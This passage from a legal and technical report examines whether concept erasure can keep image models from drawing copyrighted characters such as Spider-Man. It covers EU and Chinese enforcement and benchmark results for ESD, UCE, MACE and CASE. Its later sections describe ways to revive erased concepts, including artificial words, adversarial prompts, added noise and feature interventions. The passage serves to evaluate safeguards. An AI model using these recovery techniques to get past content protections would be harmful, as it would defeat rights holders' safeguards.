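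Following the Code gives little protection against a copyright claim. Its recitals state that adherence is not compliance with EU copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret. The Munich court also treated adherence and compliance as separate when it ruled against Suno. Peukert and Castets-Renard do not even present adherence as conclusive evidence that a provider has met its obligations under the AI Act.

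### Enforcement since August 2026

Until recently a weak copyright policy carried little risk. The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

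The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

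These are questions about documents and procedures, and a company can be fined for failing to answer. The Commission can also order corrective measures. An order to edit a model that repeatedly generates protected characters seems possible, though none has been reported. The Commission could also evaluate the model itself to check whether the safeguards in the company's policy work.

Any person or company, including a rights holder, can report a suspected breach within the AI Office's remit, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for reporting shortcomings in the provider's copyright policy. For example, a games studio could use it if an image model it had licensed inserted Spider-Man into street scenes.

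Copyright does not seem to be the Commission's most urgent concern. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, leads with the Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Duties to correct or delete a model

China's 2023 rules for generative AI refer more directly to changing a model, since Article 14, quoted earlier, lists further training among the ways to correct a problem. The provider must stop generating illegal content but can choose how to correct the problem. The Spider-Man edit fits the article well if Marvel's complaint prompted it and the model stopped producing the pictures.

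It is doubtful that prompt correction under Article 14 would also defeat a copyright claim. It should count in a provider's favour, because the Guangzhou court looked for reasonable care in the Ultraman case. But it cannot help much with pictures generated before the provider took any care, and a correction that users easily get round would probably fail, as the website's keyword filter did.

American regulators have a harsher remedy, which developed outside copyright law. If they find that a company collected training data unlawfully, they may seek deletion of the whole model, partly to stop the company from keeping what it gained from the data. This remedy is known as algorithmic disgorgement. *Forget Me Not?*, a privacy law article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, discusses such remedies in connection with the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices,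 the Justice Department and state attorneys general.

An edit cannot satisfy a deletion order, because the company still has the model afterwards. At most, a regulator could accept the edit in place of deletion. Hutson and colleagues favour a scale of remedies, with targeted unlearning for less serious violations and deletion for the most serious. They regard unlearning as a partial remedy, to be combined with continuing oversight and limits on data collection, and they warn against treating privacy as a problem that engineers can solve in advance.

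The same scale could apply to copyright, where US courts can already order the destruction of infringing articles. A developer that licensed most of its pictures and overlooked a few film stills would have a reasonable case for an edit. One that built its collection from pirated films would have a weaker case, since it would keep most of what it gained after an edit. A privacy regulator's approval would not bind Marvel in either case, because Marvel was not a party and its rights come from a different statute.

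### Engineering scores and legal standards

A duty to take reasonable precautions requires some way of telling a good edit from a bad one. Researchers have a precise definition of successful unlearning, but it does not measure what copyright law protects.

Marino and colleagues give a standard version. Let D be the training collection, D_f the pictures to forget and D_r the rest. A training procedure A produces the original model M = A(D), and an unlearning method U turns M into a new model, U(M; D_f, D_r). The ideal is a model that might equally have come from retraining on D_r alone. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For any property B that a model might have, let μ(B) be the probability that retraining produces a model with that property, and ν(B) the probability that the unlearning method does. The method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every B,

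μ(B) ≤ e^ε ν(B) + δ and ν(B) ≤ e^ε μ(B) + δ.

Here ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the random noise in the training formula. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities always match, and researchers call the method exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, a property found in 20% of retrained models can appear in at most about 23% of edited ones.

CommonCanvas illustrates why a developer could fully meet this definition and still infringe. Suppose that 95% of models retrained without official pictures of Mickey Mouse would still draw him, having learned his appearance from holiday photographs. An exact unlearning method would then also have a 95% chance of producing a model that draws him. An edit that left a model unable to draw any mouse would produce no infringing pictures of Mickey, but it would fail the definition badly because retrained models can draw mice.

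The definition is also impractical for large models, because checking it would require retraining them many times. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as scoring the edited model's outputs or trying to detect whether a given picture was in its training data. Marino and colleagues report that other researchers consider approximate unlearning insufficient for copyright, which may be why companies currently prefer prompts and content moderation.

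Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, argue that such scores measure something different from legal infringement. They write about text, where a common score, ROUGE-L, measures how far the words of one passage recur in the same order in another. A high score may reveal copying, but a low one does not rule it out, because a novelist's plot and characters can reappear in completely different words. The identity score for Mario, described earlier, has the same limitation, and no court has said how low it would need to be.

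They describe the legal test as a judgement of the overall impression of two works, but a month after they published, the Court of Justice's furniture ruling made recognisable creative elements the test instead. The new test is somewhat closer to one a developer could run, since people can list the elements of Spider-Man's costume and look for them in a sample of pictures. Someone still has to judge which elements are creative and whether they are recognisable.

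Scharrenberg and Sun also point out that no amount of testing can prove a model will never produce an infringing passage when a determined user tries to extract one. They want lawmakers to turn legal duties into specifications that software can carry out and auditors can check. They also want courts to give weight to reproducible technical evidence, which could include mathematical bounds on unlearning and records of how well a model resists attack. The bounds would need the most caution, since the kind Marino and colleagues describe measures only how close a model is to a retrained one.

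### The dispute over a safe harbour

Rights holders have a strong objection to judging developers by their efforts. Copyright normally requires permission before copying, and the Code itself describes exclusive rights as "preventive in nature" and based on prior consent. If reasonable efforts excused the infringing pictures that an edited model still produces, the developer would keep the income from its service while Marvel bore the resulting losses. The developer would also have less reason to improve its edit once a regulator had declared it reasonable.

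Some rights holders welcome regulatory duties as an addition to their existing rights. Piracy Monitor's *EU’s AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements* quotes a March 2024 statement by IFPI, the record industry's international federation, praising the AI Act for providing "first tools for rightsholders to enforce their rights". The statement predates the Code and refers to the Act's rules on disclosure and copyright policies, and it does not endorse a best-efforts defence.

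Developers have the opposite objection. A company can sign the Code, edit its model, answer every complaint and still lose in Munich. It pays for the precautions but gets no safe harbour, a rule that would protect it from liability if it took specified steps. Piracy Monitor contrasts the rights holders' view with a quoted criticism that parts of the Code "create additional legal uncertainty". Marino and colleagues ask lawmakers to endorse unlearning explicitly as a way to comply with AI regulation, and Scharrenberg and Sun would let technical evidence inform safe harbours.

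Under a US safe harbour, a website that stores files for its users generally avoids paying damages for an infringing file if it promptly removes the file after a rights holder reports it. Unlearning is only weakly comparable, although some people see it as a way to extend this procedure to AI models. Deleting a reported file is a definite act that anyone can check, whereas an edit to a model may work for one prompt and fail for the next. The developer also chose the training pictures, which makes it less like a neutral host.

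A safe harbour would create its own risks. Websites receive false removal requests, and Marino and colleagues warn of "malicious unlearning", in which someone demands the removal of material they have no right to control. A competitor could ask a developer to erase a style or a public-domain character, and a cautious developer might comply. COMMUNIA's objection to output filters also applies here. The stricter the standard for protection, the more parodies and other lawful pictures a developer is likely to suppress to be safe.

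A compromise could treat penalties and compensation separately. A developer that tested its edit against indirect prompts, fixed the failures that rights holders reported and kept records of both would not face fines or increased damages for wilful infringement. It would still owe Marvel ordinary compensation for the pictures the edit failed to prevent. This would preserve the developer's incentive to improve the edit, and it is consistent with Bogen and colleagues' advice about fines. It would not satisfy a developer that wants certainty about its total costs, or a rights holder that wants no such pictures made at all.

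EU lawmakers may take up the question. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, published on 29 September 2026, invited rights holders, AI companies and others to comment on possible further copyright measures, including measures on the use of protected works in AI. The consultation closed on 3 November. On the same day, Szpunar advised the Court of Justice that a chatbot provider's responsibility for infringing outputs may depend partly on the measures it took against them.

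## How concept erasure changes an image model

A developer that relies on an edit as a precaution will have to explain what the edit does to the model. The main methods fall into three families, which act at different points as the model turns a prompt into a picture. Researchers developed most of them on small open models, especially Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, so the evidence applies more to those models than to the commercial services that studios are suing.

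### Training the model away from a name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced the method that most later work uses for comparison. They called it ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion. The developer keeps one copy of the original network, f₀, unchanged and trains a second copy, f. For a noisy image xₜ at noise level t and a concept name c, training moves the second copy's noise estimate towards this target:

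f(xₜ, t, c) → f₀(xₜ, t) − η [f₀(xₜ, t, c) − f₀(xₜ, t)]

The term f₀(xₜ, t) is the original network's estimate of the noise without a prompt, and f₀(xₜ, t, c) is its estimate when the prompt is, say, "Spider-Man". The difference in the brackets is what the name contributes. ESD subtracts this contribution, multiplied by η, whereas ordinary generation adds it. Suppose that for one number in the noise, the original network estimates 2 without a prompt and 5 with the name. The name contributes 3, so if η is 1, the target is 2 − 3 = −1. After about 1,000 small training steps, the name pushes the picture away from Spider-Man instead of towards him.

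The original model supplies the targets, so the developer doesn't need comics or film stills. This avoids new copying that could breach an order like the one against Suno.

The effect depends on which weights the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which respond to the words of the prompt. Another, ESD-u, changes the other layers, which help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". When the researchers erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, elements of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him, so they recommend it for styles. The choice is harder for a character like Spider-Man. ESD-x would probably do little to stop the prompt "superhero fight scene" from producing him. ESD-u might stop it, but would do more damage to other pictures.

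The researchers tested ESD-x on the styles of four artists and a manga series. One of the artists, Kelly McKernan, is among those suing Stability AI and Midjourney. Thirteen people looked at real works by an artist, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21 and works by similar human artists 3.16. Imitations from the edited model averaged 1.12. The panel was small, but the drop was large, and few later studies have used human raters instead of software.

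Recent fine-tuning methods replace the fixed target with a reward. In *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026), the model generates pictures, other software scores them, and training favours those with high scores. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also uses a reward for erasure, in the flow-matching models that have largely replaced Stable Diffusion's original design. Han and Li's main experiment, on nudity, took about 12 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 150,000 processor-hours to retrain Stable Diffusion on filtered data for version 2.0.

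### Rewriting the layers that connect words and pictures

Closed-form methods calculate the new weights directly. The text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, c. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the embedding by two matrices. The first produces a "key", which determines which regions of the picture respond to the word. The second produces a "value", which determines what the word adds there.

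Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, replaces both matrices. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose each new matrix W to minimise

Σ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. The first sum covers the concepts to erase. It is small when each erased name cᵢ produces what a substitute cᵢ* used to produce, so that "Kelly McKernan" has the effect of "art", or "Spider-Man" the effect of "man". The second sum covers the concepts to preserve, and it is small when their outputs stay as they were. A standard formula for least-squares problems gives the best W in one step:

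W = (Σ W₀ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. It degrades neighbouring concepts partly because the matrix acts on every embedding, including those of words on neither list. An unlisted word whose embedding was an equal mix of "Spider-Man" and a preserved word would lose its Spider-Man half too.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *MACE* that this approach can leave traces of an erased name in the rest of the prompt, because a text encoder mixes information between words. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with the one that marks the prompt's end, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. MACE therefore begins with a least-squares edit that clears these traces from the surrounding words. It then trains a small add-on for each concept to weaken the link between the name and the regions of the picture where the concept appears.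 A final least-squares calculation merges the add-ons into one set of weights.

MACE concentrates its training on the later stages of generation. In the early stages, a portrait is a vague outline that could be anyone, so changing how the model draws that outline to erase one actor named Paul would also damage its portraits of other actors named Paul. The method needs eight pictures of each concept, which the model generates itself, so a developer sued by Marvel would have to make eight new pictures of Spider-Man in order to erase the character.

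*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) introduces CASE, a method that bases its calculation on the activity of the cross-attention layers, recorded while the model generates an image. UCE uses text embeddings, which stay the same throughout generation. In a preliminary test, Moon and colleagues gave a simple classifier six examples of each target concept and tested whether it could recognise the target in differently worded prompts. It succeeded 12% of the time using embeddings and 64% using the recorded activity.

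CASE then multiplies the key and value matrices by I − P_F(I − P_R). The identity matrix I leaves everything unchanged, P_F picks out the patterns of activity associated with the target, and P_R picks out those associated with concepts the developer wants to keep. The factor (I − P_R) protects whatever the target shares with the concepts on the keep list. If the target wears tights and the list includes other characters who do, for example, the edit is meant to leave the tights intact. *Empty SPACE* (2026) takes another approach to limiting side effects, modifying UCE's calculation so that most entries in the new matrix are zero.

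### Steering with sparse features

The third family of methods changes the model's internal activity while it generates a picture. The activity at any point in the network is a long list of numbers, each of which usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which only a few entries are active at a time. These entries tend to correspond to recognisable things, such as a texture or a kind of animal. Software can then weaken the entries associated with the target concept and convert the list back to its original form.

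Cywiński and Deja applied this idea to concept erasure in *SAeUron* (2025). Their method slows generation by about 10%. It can also attempt to suppress concepts that were not in the autoencoder's training data, but less accurately, which could be a problem when a studio introduces a new character. *SAEmnesia* (2025) added supervision to the autoencoder's training to tie particular features to particular concepts. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trained the autoencoder to keep the features of different concepts separate.

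In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) try to build this kind of steering into the weights, so that someone running a downloaded copy cannot simply leave it out. They replace one layer, between the text encoder and the rest of the network, with a substitute that does the same job through sparse features. They then rewire the features that respond to the target so that the target's name has the same effect as an empty prompt. Training the substitute takes 10 to 100 minutes, depending on the model, and each erasure then takes about a second. The rest of the network, including anything it has memorised, is unchanged.

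### How researchers score an edit

A common measure called LPIPS passes two pictures through a vision network and calculates how much the network's responses differ, so identical pictures score 0. To test an erasure, a researcher gives the original and edited models the same prompt and starting noise, then compares the resulting pictures. The score should be high when the prompt names the erased artist and low when it names anyone else.

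Han and Li applied this measure to Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one artist at a time and testing 20 prompts for each artist. For Van Gogh, their method scored 0.46 on prompts naming him and 0.12 on prompts naming other artists, while ESD scored 0.40 and 0.26. For McKernan, their method scored 0.40 and 0.14, while ESD scored 0.25 and 0.03. Han and Li's newer method was better than ESD on both counts for Van Gogh, but for McKernan it had a stronger effect on the artist's own style and also did more damage on prompts naming other artists.

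Zhang and colleagues point out that a large LPIPS distance can also mean that the edit has spoiled the picture. In their comparison of seven artist styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, three methods each came first on at least one measure, so a developer could truthfully call any of them the most effective. Their own method, CAPE, came first on an adapted version of LPIPS and on a measure of texture. ESD-x changed the pictures most according to software designed to compare styles, and MACE moved them furthest from a text description of the style.

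The UnlearnCanvas benchmark covers 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, and uses a trained classifier to identify the style or object in each picture. "Unlearning accuracy" is the share of requests for the erased style that produce a picture the classifier does not recognise as that style. "Retain accuracy" is the share of requests for other styles that produce a picture it still recognises correctly. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports unlearning accuracy of 98.4% and retain accuracy of 60.2% for UCE, and 98.6% and 81.0% for ESD. The paper's own method, which edits the text encoder, scored 96.2% and 92.7%. The older methods already suppressed the erased styles well, and the improvement since 2023 has been in leaving other styles intact.

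Classifiers can also fail on models they were not built for. Kumar and colleagues found that, before any edit, the benchmark's style classifier recognised only 2% to 6% of styled pictures from four newer models. An edit that did nothing would therefore have scored at least 94% for erasing the style.

They therefore used LLaVA, an AI model that answers questions about pictures, as the judge. To check it, two people looked at 100 pictures. Both saw the intended style in 89 of them, and LLaVA recognised it in 84 of those. This is good evidence that LLaVA rarely misses a style that people can see, but the check did not measure how often it finds a style that isn't there.

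Even with a better judge, the score should be compared with that of the unedited model. LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 32% of pictures from the unedited Flux, a 12-billion-parameter model, so Flux would have scored an unlearning accuracy of 68% without any editing. After editing with UCE, it scored 67%. Kumar and colleagues' own method scored 89%, which means that the share of pictures with a recognisable style fell from 32% to 11%.

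### Results for artists and characters

Moon and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for copyright, because they tested fictional characters and artists in the same way. They erased three artists (Van Gogh, Picasso and Frida Kahlo) and three characters (Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear) from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. They gave each edited model 10,000 variously worded prompts for the erased target, and generated 1,000 pictures of each of nine other artists or characters. A vision-language model then classified each picture by whether the artist's style or the character was present. The table gives averages and includes AdaVD, a 2025 method that adjusts the cross-attention layers during generation.

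| | Erased artist still recognised | Other artists recognised | Erased character still recognised | Other characters recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 66.3% |
| ESD (2023) | 10.3% | 40.8% | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| UCE (2023) | 37.2% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 48.2% |
| MACE (2024) | 18.9% | 45.4% | 2.9% | 33.7% |
| AdaVD (2025) | 34.7% | 63.7% | 3.7% | 66.7% |
| CASE (2026) | 20.7% | 60.1% | 7.7% | 59.8% |

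Every method suppressed the characters more successfully than the artists' styles, although three targets of each kind are too few to establish a general rule. Characters may be easier to suppress because each has one fixed appearance and a distinctive name. The difference helps developers because copyright can protect characters but generally doesn't protect styles.

CASE still produced a recognisable character in an average of 7.7% of requests, or about 770 pictures for every 10,000. The rate was 2.9% for Buzz Lightyear, 6.3% for Mickey and 13.9% for Pikachu, or about one request in seven. A developer would struggle to argue that a failure rate of one in seven meets the standard that the Guangzhou court set for Ultraman. ESD and UCE let through only about one in 80, but they degraded other characters much more. On prompts designed to defeat an edit, AdaVD let the characters through 34%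 of the time, against 11% for CASE, although it otherwise seems to combine few failures with little damage to other characters. Moon and colleagues say that the scores measure relative suppression and do not show that a character has been completely removed.

### Damage to neighbouring artists and characters

Individual results can be worse than the averages. When Moon and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse with ESD, the judge recognised the nine other characters in 24% of pictures, down from 67%. Erasing Picasso with UCE reduced recognition of the other nine artists from 64% to 5%.

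UCE's result for styles conflicts with earlier work. *DuMo* (2025) reports an LPIPS distance of only 0.05 for UCE on other artists after erasing Van Gogh, which suggests that images in their styles barely changed. In Moon and colleagues' test, the same erasure reduced recognition of other artists from 63% to 10%. The two studies used different measures and possibly different lists of artists to preserve, so a published figure may not hold for a developer's own edit.

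Erasing a concept is especially likely to damage the model's images of closely related ones. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased one dog breed, the Bluetick, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested whether a classifier could still identify other breeds in the model's images. Accuracy on those breeds fell to 46% of the original model's level with MACE, 57% with UCE and 67% with ESD-x. The paper's own method, which finds similar concepts and reinforces them, kept it at 76%. Superheroes in tight costumes may resemble one another about as closely as these dogs do, so erasing one character could also damage images of others.

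Damage from erasing a style is harder to predict than damage from erasing an object. Zhang and colleagues measured side effects on 24 other concepts, divided equally into near, middling and distant from the target. If the damage were spread evenly, each group would account for a third of it. For artist styles, the near group accounted for about 35% and the distant group for 33%. For objects, the figures were 39% and 29%. A developer erasing an object can therefore concentrate on protecting similar objects, but similarity is little help in choosing what to protect when erasing a style.

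Listing concepts to preserve during erasure helps protect the rest of the model, but it can also weaken the erasure. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu without such a list, he almost disappeared, but the model also lost much of its ability to draw other characters. As they added characters to the list, that ability recovered and Pikachu began to return. The benefit levelled off at around nine characters with six prompts each.

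All of the neighbouring characters in this test are commercial properties such as Homer Simpson, Sonic and SpongeBob. A developer might eventually have to erase them too, so losing them is not clearly a drawback for copyright compliance. Losing the ability to produce lawful pictures, such as original superheroes, would be more troubling, but the test did not measure this. The models still handled ordinary photographic subjects well. Erasing a character changed a standard image-quality score on everyday captions, where lower is better, from 13.2 to between 12.9 and 14.4 across all the methods in the table.

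### From one character to a studio's catalogue

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested UCE on 1,000 artists, erasing some and listing the rest for preservation. With up to 100 artists erased, images made from everyday captions matched their text almost as well as before, scoring 30.1 at 100 erasures against the original model's 31.3. Image quality also changed little, going from 14.5 to 15.1 on a measure where lower is better. Erasing 500 artists left the model of little use for any kind of image, with the text-matching score down to 21.1 and the quality measure up to 72.4. At 1,000 erasures, the text-matching score fell to 16.8.

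The size of the embeddings is probably part of the reason. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 768 numbers, so one matrix can satisfy at most 768 independent requirements exactly. With 1,000 artists on the two lists, the calculation can meet the requirements only approximately, and each additional erasure moves the matrix further from the original.

Tests with everyday captions may also miss earlier damage. Moon and colleagues erased up to 100 artist styles together, without a list of styles to preserve, and scored how well pictures matched prompts naming artists they had not erased. With CASE, this score fell from 25.1 after one erasure to 19.6 after 100. The score for erased artists stayed at about 16, so the gap between the two groups shrank by almost two-thirds. After 100 erasures, the gaps for UCE and MACE were only 1.2 and 1.5, which means they barely distinguished erased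 artists from the others.

Complaints also tend to arrive one at a time. Kumar and colleagues erased ten styles in succession, still a small number, and found that UCE's performance dropped sharply as errors from each edit accumulated. Their own method declined only gradually, because it rewires separate features and reaches the same result in any order. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a method called EMCID can make more than 1,000 simultaneous modifications, though modifications can include edits other than erasures.

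When Disney announced its purchase of Marvel in 2009, it said Marvel had more than 5,000 characters. A model can probably draw only a fraction of them recognisably, and only those would need erasing. But Disney also owns Pixar's and Lucasfilm's characters, other studios have their own catalogues, and many characters go by several names. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,800 artists' styles that diffusion models can imitate. Based on the published results, a developer could reasonably edit out a few dozen of the most famous characters, but erasing everything that several studios own would risk ruining the model. A company that runs its own service would do better to use filters for the rest.

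### The gap between tested and deployed models

Outside researchers can edit only models whose weights they can download, so they can't edit Midjourney. Results for Stable Diffusion bear fairly directly on the artists' suit against Stability AI, but they are much weaker evidence of how an edit would change Midjourney. Industry researchers have used the same older models. Han and Li, who work at Huawei's research centre in Düsseldorf, ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

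The older methods ESD and UCE do not transfer easily to Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, because they rely on separate cross-attention layers that these newer models lack. Lee and colleagues worked around this by editing a text encoder that Flux shares with older models, but their results on Flux concern nudity rather than artist styles or characters. Han and Li say their method would need further changes to work on Flux.

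Moon and colleagues also provide the best evidence on erasing characters from newer models. They tested Flux and SDXL, a larger successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion. Edits based on text embeddings left the characters nearly as recognisable as before across much of the range of settings. Edits based on recorded activity suppressed the characters considerably better on Flux, and increasingly better on SDXL as the researchers strengthened the edit.

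Kumar and colleagues provide the most detailed results for styles. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, their method reduced the share of pictures in which LLaVA recognised the erased style from 62% to 30%. On Infinity-8B, which builds a picture in successively finer versions instead of removing noise, the share fell from 63% to 15%. But only one of the ten styles they tested, Van Gogh's, belongs to a named artist, and the others include Cubism, watercolour and "bricks". The method also worked less well on styles missing from its training data, as a little-known illustrator's would probably be. When they trained it on five of the ten styles, its unlearning accuracy on the other five was 53%, while an unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5 would have scored about 38% across all ten.

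## What remains in the model after erasure

Most erasure scores come from prompting an edited model for the target in ordinary words and checking the pictures, so they measure suppression. To learn whether the edit also removed the target from the weights, researchers have to give the model unusual inputs, alter its internal activity or train it further on something else, then check whether the target comes back.

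### Avoiding a concept or losing it

An edited model might stop drawing Spider-Man for either of two reasons, which *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts the link between his name and the picture but leaves the model able to draw him. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of him unlikely whatever the input. Ordinary prompts can't show which has happened. A diffusion model produces a sensible picture even from a string of random letters, so if it responds to "Spider-Man" with an anonymous man in a mask, that isn't evidence that it has lost the ability to draw Spider-Man.

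Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artists' styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE, described earlier, and four other methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating the target. Task Vector trains a copy to get better at it, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that revive the target and trains the model against them. RECE repeats a calculation similar to UCE's to catch embeddings the first pass missed.

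They then tried several ways of bringing the targets back. Textual inversion uses pictures of the target to calculate an artificial word that makes the model draw it. In a completion test, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. A third test added extra noise during generation to move the process further from its usual path. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target or, in the last column, unrelated concepts.

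| | Plain prompt | Artificial word | Completion | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

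On plain prompts all seven edits appear to work, given that the classifier recognised the targets in about 78% of the unedited model's pictures. With an artificial word, it recognised UCE's targets almost that often. UCE and ESD-x therefore seem mostly to make the model avoid the target, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. The three methods that best resisted recovery of the target also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

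A single test can also make a method look more effective than it is. When the researchers searched for adversarial wording instead of calculating an artificial word, the model edited with RECE produced the target only 7% of the time. Task Vector resisted artificial words well, but when the researchers hid part of *The Starry Night* and asked the edited model to fill the gap, it produced a recognisable version.

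Several of these tests give the model information about the target through reference pictures, the visible part of a painting or the first steps of the original model's image generation, so they are weaker evidence that the edited model still held all of that information. This help does not explain the differences between methods, though, because it recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent. That may be partly because gradient ascent damaged the model.

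The noise test doesn't supply that information, so its results are the clearest evidence here that something of the erased concept survived. The rates are still on the high side, because the researchers ran the test repeatedly and kept the picture that best matched the target's name. They also argue mathematically that extra noise always leaves some chance of the concept returning, but this argument assumes that weak traces remain in the model, so it can't prove that they do.

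Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model produced in place of the target as the erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent substitute, as might happen if the model were still steered toward the target but could no longer generate it. The two ESD versions produced more varied images, closer to what a model generates without a prompt. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, although they accept that some methods fall between the two.

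*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with ten everyday categories, such as aeroplanes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested object 96% of the time before editing, and between 15% and 27% of the time after editing with ESD, UCE or a third method, Receler. Adversarial prompts raised the rate to 67% for ESD and 37% for UCE, but it stayed at 15% for Receler, which trains against such prompts. The researchers also converted a picture of the object back into starting noise and generated from that noise with no prompt. The object then returned more than 90% of the time for methods without adversarial training. Such noise still carries information about the picture, so this result is stronger evidence about image-editing tools, which work this way, than about the weights.

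### An audit of the model's internal activity

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents SAE-Audit, a method that requires the weights of both the original and the edited model. It splits both models' internal activity into features, using sparse autoencoders trained only on the original. The auditors compare how the two models respond to pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cat or a dog on the same pavement. They pick 30 features whose response to the target concept weakened after the edit, then add the original model's response on those features back into the edited model without changing the prompt or the weights. They test the result on scenes they did not use to choose the features.

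Any large disturbance could produce odd pictures, so every test had a random control that added the same values to an equal number of other features. The auditors counted a concept as recovered only if their chosen features beat the control by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test.

The study tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a total of 78 combinations. Before any recovery test, the auditors checked whether the edits had worked. In 21% of 15,600 trials, the edited model still drew the target without any help. In 11 combinations, the edit failed so often that too few suppressed pictures remained for the recovery test. Seven of those involved a method called SPEED, whose failures included Spider-Man and the *Star Wars* Stormtrooper.

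The table shows how often a detector found the target after the intervention, as a percentage. The auditors tried two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene, and each figure is the better of the two results. A dash marks a combination they could not audit.

| | Unedited model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 |
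| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 | 79 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 80 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 69 | 18 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 69 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 | 0 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 84 | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 |
| Kirchner | 89 | 5 | 0 | 6 | – | 6 | 15 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |
| ASICS logo | 78 | 9 | 0 | 27 | – | 0 | 3 |
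| Stormtrooper | 100 | 78 | 50 | 35 | – | 31 | – |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 24 | 4 | 55 | – | 3 | 33 |
| Nudity | 91 | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – |

The random control reached 44% for bicycles after SDErasure but never exceeded 14% elsewhere. By the auditors' criterion, objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations, while styles, characters and the logo came back in 14 of 39. In all five cases where a style came back, it was Seurat's. Spider-Man came back after three of the five edits that the auditors could test, most often after UCE. In the comparison by Moon and colleagues, UCE was one of the best methods at suppressing characters on ordinary prompts.

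The study was exploratory, so its low figures for styles and characters may give a developer only limited reassurance. The auditors adjusted parts of the method after seeing test results. Reporting the better result of two rules also raises the number of combinations recovered to 40 of 67, compared with 22 for one rule alone and 37 for the other.

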